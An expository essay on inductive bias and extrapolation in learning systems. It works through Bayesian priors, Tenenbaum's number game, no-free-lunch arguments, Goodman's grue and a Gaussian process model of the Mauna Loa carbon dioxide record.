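# How learning systems extrapolate beyond their training data

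## Prediction beyond the data as a prior plus an update

A learning system uses a record of past cases, its training data, to predict cases it has not met. The data might be photographs labelled with what they show, yearly temperatures, or a large body of text. Statistical models and people learn in this sense, and so do neural networks, which are programs that compute an output through layers of simple units joined by adjustable numerical weights. Training data show what happened in the recorded cases but do not determine what happens in others, so a system that makes predictions has to favour some continuations of its data over others that fit just as well. Whatever makes it do this is its inductive bias. For example, *The Human Kernel* (Wilson, Dann and colleagues, 2015) notes that someone who sees 9, 15, 21 will probably continue with 27, though other hypotheses fit the same three numbers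 and give 149.5 next. Griffiths, in *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, attributes the difference between good and bad learners to such biases, because data alone never single out one hypothesis.

In a loose sense, any input absent from the training data is beyond the data. This includes interpolation, which is prediction for new inputs that lie among the old ones, such as estimating the temperature for 1991 from records for 1990 and 1992. Extrapolation is prediction for inputs outside the region, or the kind of situation, that the training data cover, such as an estimate for 2050 from the same records. Inductive bias matters in both cases but far more in extrapolation, because most plausible curves stay close together between neighbouring data points and diverge past the last point, where no observations constrain them. The boundary of the region is easy to see when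 there is only one input variable. It is hard to draw for a photograph with thousands of pixels or a page of text, since nearly every new case falls within the range of the training data in some respects and outside it in others.

One account says that all such prediction is Bayesian inference. The learner starts with a prior, which is the set of weights it gives to the possible patterns before it sees the data. Each pattern has a likelihood, the probability that it assigns to the data that in fact turned up. Multiply prior by likelihood, rescale the results so that they add up to one, and the new weights are the posterior. In symbols, for a pattern h and data X:

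P(h | X) = P(X | h) × P(h) / Σ P(X | h′) × P(h′)

The sum runs over every pattern h′ that the learner considers. To predict a new case, the learner averages the predictions of all the patterns, weighted by their posterior probabilities. This average is called the posterior predictive. A prior is therefore an unusually exact way of writing down an inductive bias.

### An exchange from 2021

In October 2021, writers on LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning and artificial intelligence, briefly disputed whether neural networks can extrapolate at all. *The Extrapolation Problem*, by a writer using the name lsusr, described training data as points filling a bounded region of a space. lsusr called this region the interpolation zone and everything outside it the extrapolation zone. An illustration showed a network trained on part of a regular curve. Its output followed the curve where there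 were data but not outside, although lsusr wrote that a person would see the pattern at once. More data would only widen the interpolation zone, lsusr argued, so networks could not solve problems that require extrapolation, "at least if you're using today's methods". lsusr wrote that designing a transistor from texts of 1930 or earlier would refute this prediction, and made an exception for neural ordinary differential equations, in which the network learns a rate of change and an equation solver uses it to compute later states.

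A commenter replied that extrapolation is "essentially Bayesian": one starts with a good prior over the sorts of data one is likely to meet, updates it on the data one has, and generates future data from the posterior. The commenter saw no fundamental reason a neural network couldn't do this. A further argument, based on theorems about which functions large networks can approximate, drew objections in the same thread.

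The follow-up question narrowed the disagreement to whether a larger network starts with a good prior or can learn one, supposing the popular networks of the day have bad ones. The commenter answered that it can learn one, and that this is roughly what happens in pretraining, when a network trains on a broad mass of data before anyone sets it a particular task. The commenter doubted that priors built in by design help much, because transformers, the design behind today's language models, had become competitive with convolutional networks on images without their built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. According to another remark in the thread, people continue a sine wave or a spiral with ease because they already know sines and spirals. On that view, the person who "sees the pattern at once" is drawing on prior knowledge, and the illustration shows that the person and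 the network started with different priors.

So both sides could agree that the network in the picture failed, and even that its prior was to blame, but they disputed whether the failure is permanent. The Bayesian reply is also ambiguous. It may mean that a system's predictions match those that some prior would give, or that the system carries out the inference, with something inside it that serves as the weights and changes as Bayes' rule requires. The first claim is trivial if we may choose the prior afterwards, since for any single prediction there is a prior that yields it. It can be wrong, and is therefore informative, only if we fix the prior in advance or require one prior to account for many different sets of data.

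### Does 32 belong?

Tenenbaum (1999), in *A Bayesian framework for concept learning*, opens with a game small enough to work out by hand. Someone thinks of a set of whole numbers between 1 and 100, draws 16, 8, 2 and 64 from it at random, and shows them to a learner. The learner must then judge whether 32 also belongs to the set.

Suppose that the learner considers only three hypotheses: the set is the even numbers (50 members), the powers of two from 2 to 64 (six members), or the same powers without 32 (five members). All three are consistent with the four examples, but the likelihood distinguishes them. If each draw is equally likely to pick any member of the set, a set of size n gives any particular member a probability of 1/n, and any particular sequence of four a probability of 1/n⁴. That is one in 6,250,000 for the even numbers, one in 1,296 for the six powers of two, and one in 625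 for the five powers.

| Hypothesis | Likelihood | Prior | Posterior | Posterior if the priors are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers (50) | 0.00000016 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Powers of two, 2 to 64 (6) | 0.00077 | 0.499 | 0.9957 | 0.3253 |
| The same without 32 (5) | 0.0016 | 0.001 | 0.0041 | 0.6746 |

Two of the hypotheses contain 32. Their posterior weights add up to 0.996, so the learner gives 32 a chance of about 99.6 per cent. With equal priors on all three hypotheses, the same data lead to a chance of about 33 per cent, so a learner who gives the plain powers of two and the gappy set equal prior weight should bet against 32.

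The likelihood counted heavily against the even numbers. Murphy (2006), in *Bayesian concept learning*, puts the ratio in favour of the powers of two at almost 5,000 to 1 and explains it as the avoidance of a suspicious coincidence, since four draws from the even numbers would be unlikely to produce four powers of two. This preference for the smallest set that contains all the examples is called the size principle. It also favours the gappy set over the full powers of two, because the gappy set is smaller still and 32 could not have been drawn from it. Only the prior counts against it. More data could overrule the prior, since each further draw that is not 32 multiplies the odds in favour of the gappy set by 6/5. Starting from odds of 499 to 1 against, that takes 35 draws without a 32. After only four examples, the learner's answer about 32 still depends mostly on its prior.

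Averaging over the hypotheses also affects the prediction. After 16 alone, with the priors in the table, the learner gives the number 10 a chance of about 11 per cent, because the even-numbers hypothesis still carries some weight. After all four examples the chance is 0.02 per cent, because the posterior has concentrated on one hypothesis. In the commenter's last step, a draw from the posterior, the learner picks one hypothesis with a probability equal to its weight and answers according to it. Over many draws, the answers occur in the proportions that the average gives.

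The likelihood also rests on an assumption, which Murphy calls strong sampling, that the examples come from inside the set. Under weak sampling, somebody picks numbers without regard to the set and labels them as in or out. Every hypothesis that fits the labels then has the same likelihood, so their relative probabilities stay as they were in the prior. The learner in the table would put 10 at 50 per cent, however many powers of two it had seen. Much of machine learning is closer to weak sampling. The data are inputs with their correct outputs, and the choice of inputs gives no information about the function. If there is no noise, all functions that fit every example have the same likelihood, so any ranking among them comes from the learner.

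Background knowledge also enters through the prior. Murphy asks the reader to extend the numbers 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400. If they come from an arithmetic rule, 400 seems likely and 1183 does not, but if they are healthy cholesterol levels, 1183 seems likely and 400 does not. A hypothesis with a prior of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the data, so leaving a pattern off the list has the same effect as giving it no weight. As Murphy notes, a child and a mathematics professor may differ in which patterns they give zero weight, and so reach different answers from the same examples without either making a mistake in the arithmetic. Critics of Bayesian reasoning object to this subjectivity.

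### What people answer

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum tested the game on eight people, who saw one or more examples and rated the probability that each of 30 other numbers belonged to the same set. Their ratings were vague after a single example. Given 16, they rated most numbers about equally likely, with 8 somewhat above 9 or 6, and 17 above 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, their ratings were close to 1 for powers of two and close to 0 for everything else. The examples 60, 80, 10 and 30 produced the same all-or-nothing pattern for multiples of ten, though they also fit multiples of five. When the four examples followed no simple rule but were close together, as with 16, 23, 19 and 20, people rated numbers by how close they were to the examples, and the ratings dropped below one half about two or three steps outside the examples' range.

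Tenenbaum's model of these answers has the same form as the calculation above but uses a longer list of 5,083 hypotheses. Some are mathematical (odd numbers, squares, primes, multiples and powers of small numbers, numbers with the same last digit), and the rest are all the intervals of consecutive numbers between 1 and 100. Each group gets half of the prior weight. The model reproduces both kinds of behaviour with one mechanism. When the examples are four powers of two, one of the hypotheses that fit them contains far fewer numbers than the others, so the posterior concentrates on it and the predictions look like the application of a rule. Four neighbouring numbers fit many intervals of nearly equal size, so the posterior stays spread out and the averaged predictions fall gradually on both sides of the examples.

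He then removed parts of the model to see which ones the fit depended on. The full version matched the ratings with an R² of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect fit. A version without the size principle, which only counts the hypotheses that fit the examples, reached 0.74. It did well with single examples, but its predictions failed to narrow after four. A version that kept the size principle but used only the smallest consistent set reached 0.47, because it generalized far too little after one example. A second experiment, on how people extend a new word from one or three pictures, ranked the versions in the same order, with 0.98 for the full model, 0.83 without the size principle, and 0.76 with only the smallest set.

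This result supports the Bayesian description, since the same list of hypotheses and the same prior settings were used for every trial, but it doesn't show that people compute posteriors. The experiment had only eight subjects, and Tenenbaum tuned two parameters and wrote the list himself, guided by earlier data on which digits people find similar. He also offered the theory as an account of what the mind computes, and suggested that the brain might carry out that computation with separate processes for rules and for similarity. Later work has tried to replace the handwritten list. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) models human judgments in the game with hypotheses in ordinary words, which can express "powers of two", "numbers around 20", and even odd concepts such as "97 and 16".

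A larger set of human answers supports some parts of the model better than others. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) used a public dataset of 255 example sets, each of one to four numbers, with yes-or-no answers from at least nine people. It measured the distance between the model's answers and people's on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The standard Bayesian model scored 0.36, or 0.30 after its preference for rules over intervals was adjusted. Using only the most probable hypothesis instead of averaging raised the distance to 0.60, and removing the prior as well raised it to 0.66. The version without the size principle scored 0.33. Averaging and the prior therefore help the model match human answers, while the size principle, which made a large difference in Tenenbaum's experiment, adds little or nothing here. Part of the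 reason may be that the dataset includes single-example sets, where the principle has the least effect.

The same study tested o1-mini, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, on the game and found the reverse order. The version with neither prior nor averaging described its answers best, scoring 0.42 against 0.56 for the standard Bayesian model (lower is better). When shown one number, o1-mini mostly accepted that number and rejected the rest. The study didn't test newer models, so the result can't be assumed to apply to current systems. But it shows that the Bayesian description can fail for a learner that handles the same task competently once it has three or four examples.

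### How people continue a curve

In the number game, 32 lies between 16 and 64, so asking about it takes the learner beyond the data only in the loose sense. Experiments on function learning come closer to strict extrapolation, because people learn from examples how one quantity depends on another and then make predictions for values outside the training range.

People extrapolate differently from the same training data. *Function estimation* reviews an experiment in which people learned a parabola. Some continued the parabola, while others gave answers close to the output of the nearest example they had seen. People also differ on V-shaped functions. In *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, people trained on inputs from 80 to 120, with the point of the V at 100, and were tested on inputs from 50 to 75 and 125 to 150. In such experiments,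 some people extend the two arms of the V, and others continue it as a repeating zigzag. All of these continuations fit the training data. If each expresses a prior, there are several human priors, and whether someone would see a given pattern at once depends on the person.

Lucas, Sterling and Kemp (2012), in *Superspace extrapolation reveals inductive biases in function learning*, used still less informative data. Their 33 participants saw two bars of varying length and learned to predict the length of a third. The 40 training examples all lay on a single line through the square of possible pairs, while the test examples ranged over the whole square. Infinitely many surfaces pass through the values on one line, but people recovered the simple functions quite well. For "the larger of the two", the average error was 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1, and several participants could put the rule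 into words. The researchers also gave people the same functions after a quarter turn of the square, which preserves all distances between examples but makes the rule awkward to state. The error rose to 0.130 for the maximum, and from 0.123 to 0.247 for the difference between the two bars. The simplest function, a copy of one bar, was the only one for which the turn made no clear difference.

A learner that relied on distance alone would have found the turned versions no harder. People therefore seem to start with a set of rules, and they extrapolate well when the true rule is among them. A Bayesian model with such a set matched most of their answers. It gave 90 per cent of its prior weight to linear relations and only 0.1 per cent each to the maximum, the difference and the product. Such a small weight can be enough because the training values for the maximum and the difference have a kink,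 which no plane can reproduce. But the experimenters included those three rules because they were testing them. The model shows that a suitable prior would produce the behaviour, but not where people got that prior.

Wilson and colleagues tried to infer people's priors from their extrapolations. They used Gaussian processes, which are priors over whole functions. Each has a kernel, a formula for how strongly a function's values at two inputs are related. They estimated the kernel that would have produced the curves people drew beyond the data. In one experiment, 20 people extended a series of functions that all came from the same source, with the first function repeated at the end. When they extended it the second time, their curves were more confident and closer to the true amount of variation, though they still expected distant points to be more alike than they were. Their prior had shifted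 from one task to the next, which is a small example of how the LessWrong commenter expected networks to acquire a prior from related data.

Forty people also extended a sawtooth and a staircase, shapes on which standard kernels do badly. A flexible kernel fitted to the same few points of the sawtooth soon returned to its average, while one group of participants continued the teeth. The paper calls such problems trivial for human learners, but not all of its participants solved them. The sawtooth answers fell into three groups, only one of which clearly showed the pattern. For the staircase, the analysis separated the steady answers that had taken between 50 and 200 seconds from the rest, which swung up and down. The method also assumes that people's answers are draws from a posterior, so it can infer what prior they would have if they were Bayesian but can't test whether they are.

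A chain of learners reveals the prior without a fitted model. In *Iterated learning*, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky used each participant's test answers as the training data for the next participant. According to Dallinger's *Transmitting functions*, a demonstration of such chains for online experiments, the relation that people passed on drifted back to what the individual learners had believed at the start. Wilson and colleagues say that the default in such experiments is usually a straight line, most often the one on which output equals input. This default works well where quantities rise together in proportion, but a person who relies on it beyond the data will miss any bend that the data were too few to show.

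Three rival accounts explain, without appealing to a prior, why a system continues its data in one way and not another. The first points to limited capacity, since a system that can represent only a few patterns cannot fit all the noise in its data. By contrast, when Griffiths fitted eighth-degree polynomials to samples of ten noisy points from a quadratic curve, the predictions varied wildly from one sample to the next. The second points to the training algorithm, which may reach some kinds of solution far more readily than others even when all of them fit the data perfectly. The third points to structure in the data. It holds that if the world is smooth or repetitive enough, very different learners will extrapolate correctly, and their success will reveal little about any one of them.

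## Three values of an unknown function

Tenenbaum's model of the number game started from a fixed list of hypotheses. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) poses a puzzle without such a list. An unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. It maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The puzzle is to predict its value at 0.

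The identity function, f(x) = x, fits all three values and answers 0. Another function that fits is

g(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), modulo 19

where "modulo 19" means that we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19. At 4, 8 and 11 one of the brackets is zero, so g(x) equals x. At 0 the product of the brackets is −352. Adding 361, which is 19 times 19, turns this into 9, so g answers 9. The two functions differ at all 16 of the other inputs, because 19 is prime and a product is a multiple of a prime only if one of its factors is.

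Each of the 16 unobserved inputs can have any of 19 values, so 19^16 (about 288 quintillion) functions fit the data. If we fix the value at 0, 15 inputs remain free, which leaves 19^15 (about 15 quintillion) functions. That number is the same for each of the 19 possible answers, so counting functions supports 0 no more than 9 or 17.

### Learning without a preference

Suppose a Bayesian learner tries to avoid bias by giving all 19^19 functions the same prior weight. The data rule out all but 19^16 of them, and these keep equal weights, so the probability of any particular answer at 0 is

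19^15 / 19^16 = 1/19

which is what it was before the learner saw any data. More data would not help. After 18 of the 19 values, 19 functions still remain, one for each possible last value. With n inputs, k possible outputs and m observations, the probability is always k^(n−m−1) / k^(n−m) = 1/k. The reason is that equal weights on all functions amount to treating each value as a separate roll of a fair 19-sided die, and one roll carries no information about the next. This prior looks like an absence of opinion, but it contains the firm opinion that the function's values are unrelated.

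A learner without priors might pick a random function that fits the three values and then test it. The function has a 1/19 chance of being right at 0. If the learner holds back the values at two more inputs and draws functions until one predicts both, the search takes 361 draws on average, and the function that passes is still no better than chance at unchecked inputs. A cleverer procedure has the same problem, because any answer it computes from the three values is correct for exactly one in 19 of the functions that could have produced them.

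A shorter list of functions helps, but the answer then depends on the list. Of the 361 straight lines modulo 19, only the identity fits, so a learner that considers only straight lines answers 0. Of the 130,321 polynomials up to the third degree, 19 fit, and each gives a different answer at 0, so weighting them equally again gives each answer a probability of 1/19. Learning theory favours small model classes because a function from a small class is less likely to fit the data by luck. But Ebtekar and colleagues construct an equally small class, the 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, in which only g fits.

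They concede that this may feel like cheating, since they took the leading terms from g after seeing the data. They then ask what makes the class look tailored, apart from how they found it. The two classes are the same size. The lines do well and the rival class does badly if the true function is the identity, and the reverse holds if it is g. But a learner could easily have settled on the identity after the first value, and could hardly have singled out g before seeing all three. Their proposal, a prior that gives more weight to shorter computer programs, builds on this difference, but it is still a preference that the learner brings to the data.

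### Can experience supply the first bias?

Ebtekar and colleagues use a second count to answer the objection that we prefer the identity because similar guesses have worked before. The LessWrong commenter made a similar point about neural networks, which were supposed to learn a good prior in pretraining. In this count, a learner meets a series of problems and sees all 19 values of the function after each one. If each of the 19^19 possible functions is given a number, the whole series becomes a single function from a problem's place in the series to the number of its solution. Guessing the next solution is then the original puzzle on a larger scale. A learner who gives equal weight to every possible series still gives the identity a probability of one in 19^19 after seeing it a thousand times in a row.

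In the paper's toy model, evolution still depends on a prior, even though the microbes we descend from can't have known much. The model has an infinite population of creatures, each of which computes one fixed function. Each day they all receive one input, and only those that return it unchanged survive. After days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly. But if the population began with all functions in equal numbers, only one in 19 of these survivors will survive a new input on day four, the same fraction as on day one. Natural selection here works the same way as Bayes' rule, with the first population as the prior and the survivors as the posterior.

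The initial bias can be very small, however. Suppose one creature in a million computes the identity and the others are spread evenly over all functions. After three days the identity creatures make up 0.7 per cent of the survivors, and after six days with different inputs they make up 98 per cent. About 98 per cent of the population then survives the seventh day. So experience can turn a slight preference into a strong one, but it can't create a preference if all functions start out equally common. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that in real evolution the preference came from chemistry, because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing devices, so functions with simple circuits turn up more often. The commenter is right that a network can learn a prior from earlier data, provided its design and training already favour some ways of relating one problem to another.

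### Hume's problem and Goodman's emeralds

David Hume raised the general form of this difficulty in the eighteenth century, when he asked why we should expect patterns in what we have observed to continue in what we have not. Logic alone can't show that they will, since there is no contradiction in their stopping. Experience can't show this either, because arguing that such expectations have been right so far assumes that the past is a guide to the future, which is the point at issue. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) treats counting results like the one above as versions of Hume's first step. They show that any method fails in some possible situations. The count over a series of problems is closer to his second step, since it concerns the value of past success.

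In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman added that even if we knew that patterns continue, we would still not know what to predict. A thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before some future time T, or blue and not examined before T. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. For emeralds first examined after T, one pattern leads us to expect green and the other blue.

Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a definition needs a time depends on the words one starts with. To someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", "green" would need a date in its definition. The puzzle about the 19 numbers has the same symmetry. If we replace every output y with z = y − (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), the three observations stay the same, because the product is zero at those inputs, but g becomes z = x and the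 identity becomes a cubic. So nobody can call the identity the simpler function without first choosing a notation.

Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. People have often used "green" to reason from examined things to unexamined ones and have hardly ever used "grue" this way, so we should go with "green" when the two lead to conflicting predictions. The same rule favours the identity over g. This seems right as a description of how people choose. But entrenchment is a record of earlier predictions, which is evidence about the next case only for a learner who already expects later problems to resemble earlier ones. In Bayesian terms, Goodman explained where our prior comes from but not why it should suit the world.

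### Wolpert's average over all situations

The best-known mathematical statement of the problem is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain it with an example in which a learner predicts, on each of three mornings, whether that day's bowl of oatmeal will be tasty, based on the earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for predicting. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule has an expected error of one half, including the rule that predicts the opposite of what happened the day before.

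Wolpert's theorem extends this to learning a classification with two labels from examples. Averaged uniformly over all the ways labels could depend on inputs, every learning algorithm has the same expected error, one half, on inputs outside its sample. In Wolpert's view, cross-validation, which chooses between methods by testing them on data held back from training, has no more formal justification than "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the method that did worst. He added that he was not claiming that algorithms perform equally well in the real world.

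Critics objected to the uniform average. Rao and colleagues argued in 1995 that it describes a completely random universe, in which learning is impossible by definition. Equal weights on 19^19 functions describe the same kind of universe. A theorem that all methods do equally badly in such a universe gives little reason to distrust a method in our own.

Wolpert answered that anyone who rejects the uniform average must justify a different one. He also showed that if we average over possible priors, as many favour one algorithm as favour its rival, so the uniform case is typical. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this argument relies on the same questionable kind of average, now taken over priors. They also doubt that any physical process generates learning situations with definite probabilities. Finally, they think the burden was on Wolpert to defend his assumption in the first place, and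 they seem to be right about this.

Without the average, a weaker claim still holds. For any fixed rule from data to predictions, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other rule does well. A learner that always fits a straight line will fail if the true function is g, while a learner that uses the rival class of cubics would succeed. This shows that no rule works everywhere and that each must have a bias, but it doesn't show that all rules are equal.

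### Guarantees relative to a model class

Sterkenburg and Grünwald then question whether standard learning methods are fixed rules of this kind at all. Many of them take two inputs, the data and a model class that the user supplies. One such method, empirical risk minimisation, picks the function in the class that makes the fewest errors on the training sample. If the class has |F| members and the sample has n examples, the expected error of the chosen function on new examples exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most

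√(ln |F| / 2n).

With a million functions and 10,000 examples, that is 2.6 percentage points. The reverse method, which picks the function with the most training errors, ends up within the same distance of the worst function in the class. So if the class contains a useful function, there is a provable reason to prefer the first method. The two methods tie under Wolpert's average only because the best and worst functions in any such class then both have an error of about one half.

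The guarantee does not cover the choice of class. If the true function is g, no straight line agrees with it at more than three of the 19 inputs. A learner who finds the best line achieves everything the guarantee promises but is still wrong at the other 16. According to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), a method can be justified relative to a model, but no model has an absolute justification. Bayesian learning has the same limitation. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) describes the usual Bayesian view that rationality governs how we update but does not dictate the prior, which expresses assumptions we can't ultimately justify.

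The bound also covers only in-distribution generalisation, because it assumes that the training examples and the later cases are independent draws from one source. If that source only produces inputs between 4 and 11, the bound does not constrain the value at 0, even when the class is a good one. Relying on a prediction there requires another reason. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also admit that their division between method and model is hard to draw for neural networks. A large network can represent almost any function, so the choice of class imposes hardly any preference, and much depends on which of the many fitting solutions the training procedure reaches.

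### Bismuth, wax and local facts

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, rejects the search for a general rule. He compares two inferences: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do. They have the same form, but the second is weak, while the first is so safe that chemists put such figures in textbooks after measuring a few samples. This is because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton argues that facts of this kind justify any inference from observed to unobserved cases. He says "All induction is local" because such facts hold only within a particular domain.

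He treats simplicity the same way. When scientists draw the simplest curve through their points, they rely on what they already believe about the process. Someone who studies growth will prefer an exponential to a fifth-degree polynomial that fits equally well, even though the exponential, written as a polynomial, has infinitely many terms. On this view, the puzzle of the three values has no answer until we learn what the function is. If it is a cipher that shifts every number by the same amount, one value determines all the others, and the answer at 0 is 0. If it records the order of a shuffled pack of 19 numbered cards, the card at 0 is equally likely to be any of the 16 that haven't turned up yet. If it records rolls of a 19-sided die, each answer has a probability of 1/19.

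Norton says we infer the licensing facts from other facts, and those from others again. He thinks this regress is less serious than the one Hume's argument creates for general rules, because each step is ordinary science: chemists can explain why they believe that samples of an element are alike. He leaves open where the chain ends, perhaps in brute facts of experience. Sterkenburg and Grünwald are not convinced that a local view escapes scepticism, and the count over a series of problems supports their doubt. If a learner gives every combination equal weight, no collection of past facts favours any new one, so some preference must enter before the first inference. Norton could answer that nobody was ever in that position, since even "the ball is red" already groups the ball with other balls and other red things. That may well be true, but then the bias lies in the grouping. *The Facts of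 the Matter* (2022) raises a different objection, that facts about the case can't settle the main disputes between theories of induction, which concern what standards and aims inference should have.

We can largely restate Norton's facts as a prior. A learner who knows that bismuth is an element gives almost all its prior weight to hypotheses on which every sample melts at the same temperature, and spreads that weight over the possible temperatures. One careful measurement then nearly settles the melting point of all samples. For wax, the learner spreads the weight over hypotheses on which samples differ, so measuring one sample settles little about the others. We can restate the three versions of the number puzzle just as easily. Norton himself describes a Bayesian analysis with its probabilities filled in as a small inductive logic adapted to the facts of one domain. His later book, *The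 Material Theory of Induction*, sets out Bayes' rule with every probability conditional on background knowledge, which is where such facts would go. Restating the facts as a prior also shows how much each new measurement should change the prediction.

A weight of 0.99 doesn't show whether it rests on two centuries of chemistry or on a whim. If we state the assumption behind it, such as that samples of an element are alike, we know what to investigate and which predictions to withdraw if the assumption fails. It can fail for sulphur, which has several forms that melt at different temperatures. A Bayesian can recover part of this by treating the assumption as a hypothesis with its own probability, so that evidence from copper and tin bears on bismuth, but that hypothesis then needs a prior too.

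Using a prior also means assigning probabilities even when the facts may give no basis for them. Someone who knows that the 19 values come from a fair die and someone who knows nothing about them may both give each value a probability of 1/19, though only the first has a reason to. Norton gives a case in which no ordinary prior works. In the steady-state theory of cosmology, hydrogen atoms appear at random and uniformly throughout an infinite space. The probabilities that the next atom will appear in each cubic mile must add up to one, but they add up to infinity if every cubic mile has the same positive probability and, under the usual rules of probability, to zero if every cubic mile has probability zero.

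Norton's facts also support an inference whether or not the person making it knows them, whereas a prior is part of the learner. Two systems might both answer 0 in the puzzle because they favour straight lines. If the numbers came from a cipher, that preference matched the source, and the systems should also be right at the other inputs. The systems would give the same answer for the same reason if the numbers came from a die, but any correct answer would be luck.

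## Forecasting atmospheric carbon dioxide with a Gaussian process

The puzzle about the 19 numbers has no agreed answer, partly because nobody knows where the numbers come from. Atmospheric carbon dioxide is an easier case because we have good measurements and know a fair amount about what drives them. *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) uses it to show how a forecast follows from an explicit prior. The method carries out the Bayesian update algebraically, so we know it is a Bayesian learner rather than something that only resembles one, and we can ask how much of the forecast came from the data.

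The prior is a Gaussian process, which Wilson and colleagues also used to analyse the curves people drew. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A mean function and a kernel specify it. The mean function is often set to zero after subtracting the average of the data. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. If the covariance is high, we can predict one value much more accurately once we know the other.

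When several quantities are jointly normal and we observe some of them, the rest are still normal, with a new mean and variance. For a prediction at a new input x\*, these are

mean = **k**ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ **y**

variance = k(x\*, x\*) − **k**ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ **k**

Here **y** lists the observed values, K holds the kernel's value for every pair of observed inputs, **k** lists its values between x\* and each observed input, σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the observations. The variance is the prior variance at x\* minus the part the data explain. Rasmussen (2006) points out in *Advances in Gaussian Processes* that the variance doesn't contain **y**. With a fixed kernel, the width of the forecast depends on where we measured, not on the values we observed.

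### One observation, three kernels

Suppose that the only observation is 2 at x = 1, without noise, and we want the value at x = 4. The formulas shrink to

mean = 2 × k(4, 1) / k(1, 1)

variance = k(4, 4) − k(4, 1)² / k(1, 1)

| Kernel | k(1, 1) | k(4, 1) | k(4, 4) | Prediction at 4 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, length 1 | 1 | 0.011 | 1 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Linear, k = x times x′ | 1 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
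| Periodic, period 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The squared-exponential kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2), describes smooth functions whose values become nearly unrelated a few units apart. An observation at x = 1 therefore has almost no influence on the prediction at x = 4, which falls back to the prior mean of zero. The linear kernel describes straight lines through the origin with a random slope, so one point fixes the whole line. The periodic kernel describes functions that repeat every 3 units, so the value at x = 4 equals the value at x = 1.

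All three rows use the same data and update rule, so the difference between 0.02 and 8 comes from the kernel alone. Duvenaud writes in *The Kernel Cookbook* that the choice of kernel "determines almost all the generalization properties" of a Gaussian process model. This also matters outside Gaussian processes, since very wide neural networks can behave like kernel methods.

Adding two kernels gives a prior for the sum of two independent functions. For the sum of the linear and periodic kernels, k(1, 1) is 2 and k(4, 1) is 5, so the prediction at 4 is 5, with a standard deviation of about 2.1. The update attributes half of the observed value of 2 to a line and half to a cycle, but the split is uncertain because one point can't separate them. The carbon dioxide model adds more kernels in the same way and is fitted to hundreds of points.

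### The model of the Mauna Loa record

Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii in March 1958. Rasmussen (2025), in *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Growth Rate*, describes a rise from about 315 parts per million (ppm) in that year to about 425 in 2025. The level also follows a yearly cycle, falling for four and a half months from the middle of May, when northern plants take up the gas, and then climbing back more slowly. Rasmussen and Williams used the monthly averages up to the end of 2003 and built their kernel as a sum of four components, each modelling a visible feature of the record.

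A squared-exponential kernel with a very long length scale models the trend. A periodic kernel multiplied by a slowly decaying one models the yearly cycle and lets its shape change over decades. This flexibility was sensible because the difference between peak and trough grew from 5.8 ppm in 1960 to 7.0 ppm in 2022. A rational quadratic kernel, which works like a mixture of squared-exponential kernels with many length scales, models irregularities that last from months to several years. The fourth component is noise, partly independent from month to month and partly correlated between neighbouring months.

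Eleven adjustable numbers, or hyperparameters, set the sizes and lengths of these components. *Gaussian process regression (GPR) on Mauna Loa CO2 data*, an example from the software library scikit-learn, lists the book's fitted hyperparameters. The last column of the table, computed from them, gives the correlation between a component's values 20 years apart.

| Component | Size (ppm) | Length or decay time | Correlation after 20 years |
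|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term trend | 66 | 67 years | 0.96 |
| Yearly cycle | 2.4 | 90 years | 0.98 (same time of year) |
| Medium-term irregularities | 0.66 | 1.2 years | 0.02 |
| Correlated noise | 0.18 | 1.6 months | 0 |
| Independent noise | 0.19 | none | 0 |

A 20-year forecast therefore consists almost entirely of the trend and the cycle, while the other components only widen its uncertainty range. According to a notebook for the PyMC3 library, the kernel fixes the cycle's period at exactly one year instead of fitting it to the data. The modellers knew that seasons repeat annually and wrote this into the prior. The data determined the size and shape of the cycle and how quickly it changes.

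### The forecast and the later measurements

The book's forecast runs for 20 years from the end of 2003. It continues the rise and the seasonal swing, with a 95 per cent band that widens further into the future. Rasmussen and Williams published it as a graph, so later refits of the same kernel are easier to check numerically. One refit, GaussianProcesses.jl's *Time series example with Mauna Loa data*, uses data from 1958 to 2004 and compares its predictions with roughly ten later years of measurements. The predictions follow the trend and the seasons at first, then gradually fall below the measured values.

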